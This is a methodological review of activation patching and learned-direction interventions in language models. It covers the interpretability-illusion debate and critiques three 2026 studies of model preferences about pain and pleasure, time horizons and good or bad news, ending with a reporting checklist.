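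The experiment has an advantage over most preference experiments because its models learned an exact rule and wrote down their states. It also edits an earlier token that attention reads later, rather than the final token. A similar test is still possible in the "2 or 3" game. After copying the vector from the pain prompt, a researcher could raise the reward for option 3 in the recipient from 3 points to 300. If a large enough reward normally leads the model to choose 3 on pain prompts, a model that weighs pain against points should also choose 3 after the patch. If the vector instead held "say 2", it would still push the model towards "2" by about the same amount.

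A change in output alone would not have distinguished these cases. In the same Q8 model, a steering vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out examples, not far below the edit's 80%. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, so it was not simply another way of writing the same state.

### Patching one direction instead of the whole vector

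A more direct way to credit a concept is to copy only the part of the vector that represents it. For a direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

x_patched = x_corrupted + [v · (x_clean − x_corrupted)] v

Patching along a direction v replaces the corrupted run's value along v with the clean run's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer.

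Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

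Suppose a model has three hidden units, and its output is twice the second plus the third. A corrupted input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a clean input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is full recovery. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch works by moving half of the first unit's difference between the inputs into the second unit, which no input activates.

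The same thing can happen in a language model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024, conference version), Makelov, Lange and colleagues trained directions to change which of two names GPT-2 small predicts in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They patched the final token at two places in the ninth block. The table shows the fall in the margin as a percentage of its original value, so 100% means the margin reached 0.

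| Place | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without the part that later computation ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the feed-forward network | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after the block | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the original preference, so this network doesn't normally carry the information. Yet copying just one direction within it removed almost half of the margin. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the network's output by itself eliminated most of this effect. The network maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The same removal hardly changed the effect of a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions there, where no connection bypasses the patch, and checking them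 by more than their effect on the model's output.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, and that a useful direction will often include some of them. In their view, a dormant route revealed by a patch is a fact about the network's causal structure. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, is also an author of the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

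Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the three-unit network. The third unit, which everyone accepts as the real route, has a component that doesn't affect the output, and removing it left only 20% of the effect. But they patched with the shortened remainder, whereas the original test patches along the line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, both the third unit and the illusory direction keep their full effect, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units gives the illusory direction the role of the real one.

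Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward network changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so a single component that moves half of the margin has a large effect. Their second experiment used facts such as the location of a landmark, and they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only learn to return the donor's answer and may fail on every other fact. The conference version acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset.

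Later work has turned the argument into a measurement. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole vector at the same place. Let Δ be the clean vector minus the corrupted one, and let w be the gradient of the margin, which gives the margin's response to a small change in each entry. For small changes,

effect of patching v ≈ (w · v)(v · Δ)

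The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the other directions together reduce the margin.

In two dimensions, suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1, patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of −0.207. Δ is the concept here, so the halfway direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

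In six small models, patching directions that DAS had trained with its usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one word of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the whole vector produced 9% of the clean-to-corrupted gap and the learned direction produced 86%. Someone who saw only the 86% would think the patch had restored most of the preference from information the model keeps there. After the last block, where the whole vector must score exactly 1, the learned directions typically scored between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. Training them to match the actual gap, rather than to maximise the answer's probability, reduced the typical error to 3%.

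Inflated effects can also occur in the residual stream. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated there moved the margin by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle whether such an excess is an illusion or evidence of latent structure. Their comparison shows how much of the effect the network produces when it receives its own complete state. They also find that patching a direction taken from the difference between two groups' average vectors should not have a larger effect than patching the whole vector, at least for small changes and when all the pairs differ along one direction.

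It is less clear how often learned directions rely on dormant routes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* divides departures from natural activity into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden routes. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, researchers planted such routes in four language models and made sure that ordinary prompts never activated them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" and the planted routes left visible traces in individual neurons, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those routes. On this task, the distance between a patched vector and its nearest natural neighbour did worse than chance at identifying these cases.

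In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the researchers patched the final token and barred distributed alignment search (DAS) from the directions that carry the real signal. The check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal, so the low figures don't rule out reliance on abnormal activity.

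Copying the whole vector avoids the score inflation that comes from training a direction, but it can't show which concept is responsible. A researcher who patches a direction should also report the whole vector's score at the same layer. If the whole vector scores 0.1 and the direction scores 0.9, the direction can control the preference, but copying the model's own vector at that layer produces little of that effect.

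### Other prompts

Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same prompts overstates how well the result generalises. Tai split the problems in half at random 5,000 times, chose layers on one half and tested them on the other. In the three cases with clear localisation, the two halves agreed on the single best layer in 0%, 33% and 49% of the splits. Groups of layers that passed a threshold were much more stable, and their recovery on the held-out problems exceeded that of the other layers by 18 to 45 percentage points.

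New prompts should also change whatever the original pairs had in common. In the "2 or 3" game, this might be the wording of the pain clause, the number of points and the order of the options. The control donors also have to be tested on the new prompts. When Tai took the layer chosen on school problems and patched it on 50 harder ones, with Qwen2.5-7B and the riddle, clean vectors recovered 28% of the answers and random vectors recovered 24%. Intervening at that layer still worked, but there was again no clear sign that the clean content mattered.

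## Three studies of model preferences, examined

Three studies of model preferences, published between February and June 2026, overwrote residual-stream vectors in language models. Bianco and Shiller studied responses to pain and pleasure, using the choice between "2" and "3" that is the running example here. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied responses to investments that pay out after short or long waits, and Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, measured how warmly a model responds to good and bad news. All three measured the scores of output tokens, which are not evidence of feelings or welfare.

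| | Bianco and Shiller | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Venkatesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| Difference between prompts | pain or pleasure | deadline, reward or delay | good, bad or neutral news |
| Vector written in | average over a class of prompts | vector from the paired run | vector from the paired run |
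| Position | last token | last token before the choice | not stated |
| Depth | after block 16 of 42 | all 36 blocks | input to every block |
| Score | raw margin | normalised, both directions | raw change, and the layer where it is largest |

### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B-it

Bianco and Shiller wrote the average pain or pleasure vector into the final token after block 16. They also tried subtracting only the vector's component along the pleasure-minus-pain direction.

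| Intervention | Mean margin, "2" minus "3" | Change | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.250 | | |
| Class average written in | 1.250 | 0 | 1.250 and 1.250 |
| Component removed | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.125 and 1.125 |

Bianco and Shiller call both removing a component and replacing it with a class average tests of necessity. The name fits removal, but what a class average tests depends on the prompt that receives it. A pain average in a pain prompt keeps the kind of feeling and removes whatever is particular to that prompt, such as the intensity of the pain. A pleasure average in a pain prompt replaces the kind of feeling, so it tests both whether the model depends on its own vector and whether an average pleasure vector can produce the pleasure choice. The table has one row for both averages, so it doesn't separate these cases. Bianco and Shiller also warn that a swap without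 closely matched donors may fail to create the intended state.

It is also unclear whether there was any preference to move. In a preliminary test, the prompts described the feeling either with a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild". With numbers, the model chose "2" in 99.2% of pain trials and 97.8% of pleasure trials. With words, it chose "2" in 98.5% of pain trials but "3" in 99.25% of pleasure trials, so only the worded prompts have a clear gap between pain and pleasure. After the swap, every margin was exactly 1.25, the same as the average before it. If the row covers both kinds of prompt, the simplest explanation is that they had the same margin to begin with. The normalised score would then be undefined, and even a perfect patch would not have changed the margin.

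The margin is surprisingly small too. A margin of 1.25 makes "2" about 3.5 times as probable as "3", yet when a number described the pain, the model chose "2" 494 times and never chose "3". The prompts in the two experiments probably differed, perhaps in their chat formatting.

It is also unclear which option carries the pleasure. The description of the task puts it on option 2, while the description of the prompts implies that the word "pleasure" replaces "pain" on option 3. This affects how we interpret the steering experiment, which added a multiple of the pleasure-minus-pain direction to the same vector. Adding 200 units raised the margin from 1.25 to 2.19, a shift towards "2", and subtracting 200 lowered it to −0.31. This fits a model that favours the pleasurable option if the pleasure is on option 2, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if the pleasure is on option 3.

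Steps of one or two units had almost no effect. When Bianco and Shiller steered after block 14, the effect reversed. To check the code, they also steered along the difference between the output vectors for "2" and "3", which raised the margin by 49.8. This confirms that the hook writes to the stream and that the margin responds, but not that the pleasure-minus-pain direction is special. To test that, they would need to steer along random directions of the same length.

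Some of the reported effects are close to the limit of numerical precision. Almost every margin in the paper is a multiple of 0.0625, which suggests 16-bit arithmetic. When Bianco and Shiller replaced the output of single attention heads in block 15 with class averages, the largest difference between pleasure and pain prompts was 0.063, or one such step, so the figures are too coarse to rank the heads. Replacing all 16 heads produced a difference of 0.188, but replacing the block's combined attention output produced only 0.063. These two patches should give nearly the same result, though not exactly, because Gemma normalises the combined output. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that they used small prompt sets and gave no confidence intervals.

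The probe's perfect score also needs a better baseline. The probe separated pain from pleasure with a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.741. But if every prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure", counting words should separate the prompts perfectly. The probe's higher score is therefore no evidence that it found anything beyond the word itself.

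The patching result supports a conclusion only about these averages at this one depth. Bianco and Shiller describe blocks 15 and 16 as late and suggest that attention there passes information to the final position immediately before the output, but 26 blocks still follow. The pleasure-minus-pain direction also correlated most strongly with the digit logits at the second-to-last token (about 0.985), and a final-token patch leaves that position unchanged. A stronger test would pair worded pain and pleasure prompts of equal intensity, check the gap in each pair, and patch all 42 layers.

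### Short-term and long-term choices in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the model a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline and asked for the option with the greatest benefit by then. From 4,588 prompts, the researchers selected 71 pairs whose token positions they could align and whose margins differed enough. Both prompts state a deadline in 57 of the pairs, neither does in 10, and only one does in 4, so the average score covers several kinds of change.

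The model answers in the form "I choose: a)", and the researchers overwrote the residual stream at the last token before the letter. The forward score began to rise around layer 19 or 20, counting from 0, and was close to 1 by layer 24, with 11 layers still to run.

In layers 20 to 23, the reverse score exceeded the forward score by up to 0.39. The paper calls this difference the redundancy gap and interprets it as a sign that the model encodes the preference redundantly. But redundancy works like an OR gate, so it should make the forward score higher than the reverse score. A higher reverse score fits an AND gate, where the choice needs both the final vector and the matching context.

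The sign of the gap also depends on which prompt is labelled clean, because swapping the labels swaps the two scores. In one pair the researchers examined in detail, the reverse effect appeared one or two layers later than the forward effect, so the gap there had the opposite sign, but they describe the pair as consistent with the average. They avoided this problem in their goal classification task by treating the two directions as two different changes of answer, without calling one necessity and the other sufficiency.

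#### The attention output of layer 24

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched single components, such as one layer's attention output, at every position. This is informative for a component because the rest of the residual stream stays as it was. Writing the corrupted attention output of layer 24 into the clean run removed about 56% of the gap, more than any other attention or feed-forward component. The next three components scored about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24. The four scores add up to nearly 1.4, so they are not shares of the total effect.

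The 0.56 is good evidence that the choice depends on something attention moves in that layer. It doesn't show what attention moves, or how much of it reaches the final token directly. Layer 24 was also the most important attention layer at the final token in the goal classification task, where the answers are "short" and "long" instead of option letters. This makes it less likely that the layer only handles the letters "a" and "b". Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open whether the two tasks share a representation of time or only a step that turns a decision into an answer.

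They have not yet run the most useful control for this question, patching between two prompts of the same class, for example from one short-term goal to another. If such a patch moves the margin as much as a patch between classes, the difference between short-term and long-term goals can't be the cause.

#### When the margin hides other answers

The pair examined in detail differed in one sentence, which set an eight-month deadline. The forward score rose to about 1.4 around layers 24 and 25, then returned to 1. An overshoot like this doesn't necessarily mean there was an error.

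The spread of the model's output is more of a concern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured its entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads. Entropy was about 0.05 when they patched early layers and peaked at 1.4 around layer 22 or 23. They interpret the peak as genuine uncertainty between the two choices. But two equally likely answers give an entropy of only 0.69, and 1.4 corresponds to about four equally likely tokens, so much of the probability must have gone to tokens other than the two answers. The half-restored margin at those layers may therefore partly reflect a disrupted state, which a score based on two logits can't show.

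#### Choices that follow the order of the options

In a separate test of 960 investment prompts, the researchers asked whether the model made the same choice when the two options traded places.

| Deadline | None | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice in both orders | 92% | 100% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 100% |

With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month investment can pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year one in 47% to 53% of cases. At those deadlines it nearly always chose whichever option came first, so the near-even split reflects the order of the options rather than indifference between them.

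A tendency to choose the first-listed option can mislead a patching experiment. Suppose the clean prompt has a two-year deadline and lists the six-month option first, so the model chooses it. The corrupted prompt has no deadline, and the model chooses the ten-year option. Patching the clean run's final-token vector into the corrupted run could give a normalised effect of 1 whether the vector encodes a choice of the first option or a choice of the earlier payment based on the deadline.

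Even if researchers generate every pair in both orders, they need to check the balance again after filtering. When the ten-year option comes first, the model chooses it under the two-year deadline, and usually without a deadline too. The gap between its preferences with and without the deadline then disappears, and the filter discards the pair. All the surviving pairs list the six-month option first.

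Prompts with a six-month deadline would be better donors, because the model makes the same choice in both orders. A researcher could then patch in vectors from two prompts where the model chooses the same investment, one listing it first and the other second. The two vectors should both move the recipient towards that investment if they encode the preferred investment, but in opposite directions if they encode its position.

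The same uncertainty affects the pair with the eight-month deadline. The model chose the six-month option, which came first, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as coherent reasoning about the deadline. Eight months lies between a deadline where option order made no difference and one where it almost completely determined the choice. In another example in the paper, with the same options and deadline, the model chose the ten-year investment. Reversing the order in this pair would be a simple way to check whether order affected the choice.

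To balance the order of the options, half of the 160 questions in the goal classification task asked whether a goal was "short-term or long-term", and half used the opposite order. The table gives the average logit of "short" minus that of "long".

| Order in the question | Short-term goals | Long-term goals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short-term" first | 11.8 | −13.6 | 25.4 |
| "long-term" first | 13.6 | −10.2 | 23.8 |

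For both kinds of goal, the margins shifted towards "short" when it came second. Most of this shift cancelled out in the gap. The two halves may contain different goals, so order may not account for all of the shift.

The investment results support the conclusion that, by layer 24, the vector before the answer can transfer the choice from one prompt to another in the selected pairs. They don't yet distinguish a preference about time from a preference based on where an option is listed.

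### Good and bad news in three small models

Venkatesh used 100 situations, each with three versions. In one situation, the writer has been accepted into a PhD programme, has been rejected, or has just received an email about it. The neutral version is the corrupted prompt for both the good and the bad news. The score is the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The comparison words are mostly neutral, so the score measures warmth more than a contrast between happiness and sadness.

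Venkatesh copied the clean residual stream into the neutral run at the input to each block and recorded the layer with the largest change. This layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news, depending on the model. Venkatesh concludes that models process negative outcomes earlier than positive ones.

#### Which positions the patch overwrites

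The description of the patch gives a layer but no token position. Some heatmaps in the paper show one position at a time, and the steering experiment uses the last token. An earlier post by Venkatesh, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* (2026), describes patching "one layer at a time" and doesn't name the positions either.

If the patch covered every position, the change would be the same at every layer, and only rounding would determine the peak. If it covered just a matching final token, the change would go from 0 to the full difference between the clean and neutral runs. In that case, the reported pattern could arise even if the model processed good and bad news in the same way, as these invented values show.

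| Layer patched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, raw change | 0 | +1 | +3 | +5 | +6 | layer 4 |
| Bad news, raw change | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −6 | layer 0 |
| Either, divided by its gap | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | layer 4 |

The two raw curves are mirror images. A successful patch from bad news lowers the score, so the largest signed value is at the layer where the patch does nothing. The forced endpoint shifts the good-news peak towards the end, and the forced starting value of 0 shifts the bad-news peak towards the beginning. Dividing by the gap removes this difference, because a negative change divided by a negative gap gives a positive score.

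Venkatesh probably used signed values. The paper defines the effect as the change in score, selects its maximum, and uses brighter colours in the heatmaps for larger positive changes. But it also calls the size of the peak a "magnitude", which could mean an absolute value. The steering results fit the signed version. Venkatesh took a bad-news direction from the early layers selected by patching and added it to neutral prompts. The response was inverted in the Llama model and weak in the two Qwen models, which is unsurprising if the selected layers were those where bad news had the least effect.

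The endpoints can't fully explain the good-news peak. If the final value alone determined it, the peak should be close to the last layer, but it was typically not far past the middle. With either a final-token patch near the output or a patch of every position, the largest good-news effect should also be at least about as large as the gap. Prompts with larger gaps should therefore have larger peaks, but the rank correlations were only 0.11 to 0.37. Large overshoots in some prompts, averaging over positions, or a fault in the code could weaken the correlation. The full curves, with the patch after the last block added, would help distinguish these explanations.

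Venkatesh reports highly significant differences between the good-news and bad-news peaks in all three models. Selecting the signed maximum of two mirror-image curves would also produce a significant difference, so the small p-values don't rule out this explanation.

#### What the flip test adds

To check that models weren't responding only to the topic, Venkatesh counted the situations in which good news raised the score and bad news lowered it. This happened in 69%, 80% or 85% of them, depending on the model. The test compares unpatched runs, so it provides no information about layers.

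It also adds little to the separate results for good and bad news. The Llama model's score moved in the right direction for 79% of good news and 88% of bad news. If these successes were independent, both would occur in about 70% of situations (0.79 × 0.88). The same calculation gives 79% and 85% for the Qwen models, almost exactly the reported rates. Venkatesh compares the rates with a chance level of 50%, but two independent coin tosses would produce the required pair of signs only 25% of the time.

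The test is evidence against the model responding only to the topic, since both scores would then move in the same direction. It can't rule out that the model responds to single words, because the difference between "accepted" and "rejected" could be enough to produce the result. A better test would use the same word in both bad and good news, as in "my appeal was rejected" and "their appeal against me was rejected".

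The steering result for good news is more direct. Adding 10 units of the good-news direction at the last token raised the score for 92% to 100% of neutral prompts, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%. Adding and subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much of this effect is specific to good news. Together, the results support the claim that the news changes the models' next-token probabilities and that a direction derived from good news can raise the score. They don't establish that bad news is processed first. Venkatesh writes that the models are not feeling anything and that the claim concerns only internal structures that affect the output.

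### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Why these studies show that it matters |
|---|---|
| Both prompts in full, with chat formatting and any supplied start of the answer | The pleasure in the game could be on option 2 or option 3 |
| Clean and corrupted margins for each pair | A patch can't restore a preference if the two prompts produce the same one |
| Number of pairs before and after filtering, by option order and label | Filtering can undo the balance of a prompt set |
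| Source of the vector: one matched run or an average | An average may not represent the state of any matched run |
| Token positions overwritten | Patching every position gives the same result at every layer |
| Layer numbering, side of the block, and total number of blocks | A layer described as late may have 26 blocks after it |
| Score formula, its sign, and which choice counts as clean | A signed maximum can turn mirror-image curves into an early and a late peak |
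| The whole curve, including the patch after the last block | A peak layer alone can't reveal a fault or an effect of the endpoints |
| Forward and reverse scores for the same pairs | The two can differ, and their difference changes sign with the labels |
| Results for mismatched donors, or for random directions when steering | A large intervention may move the margin whatever it contains |
| Probability given to tokens outside the measured pair | A half-restored margin can accompany a disrupted output |
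| Confidence intervals and numerical precision | An effect of 0.063 may be one rounding step |
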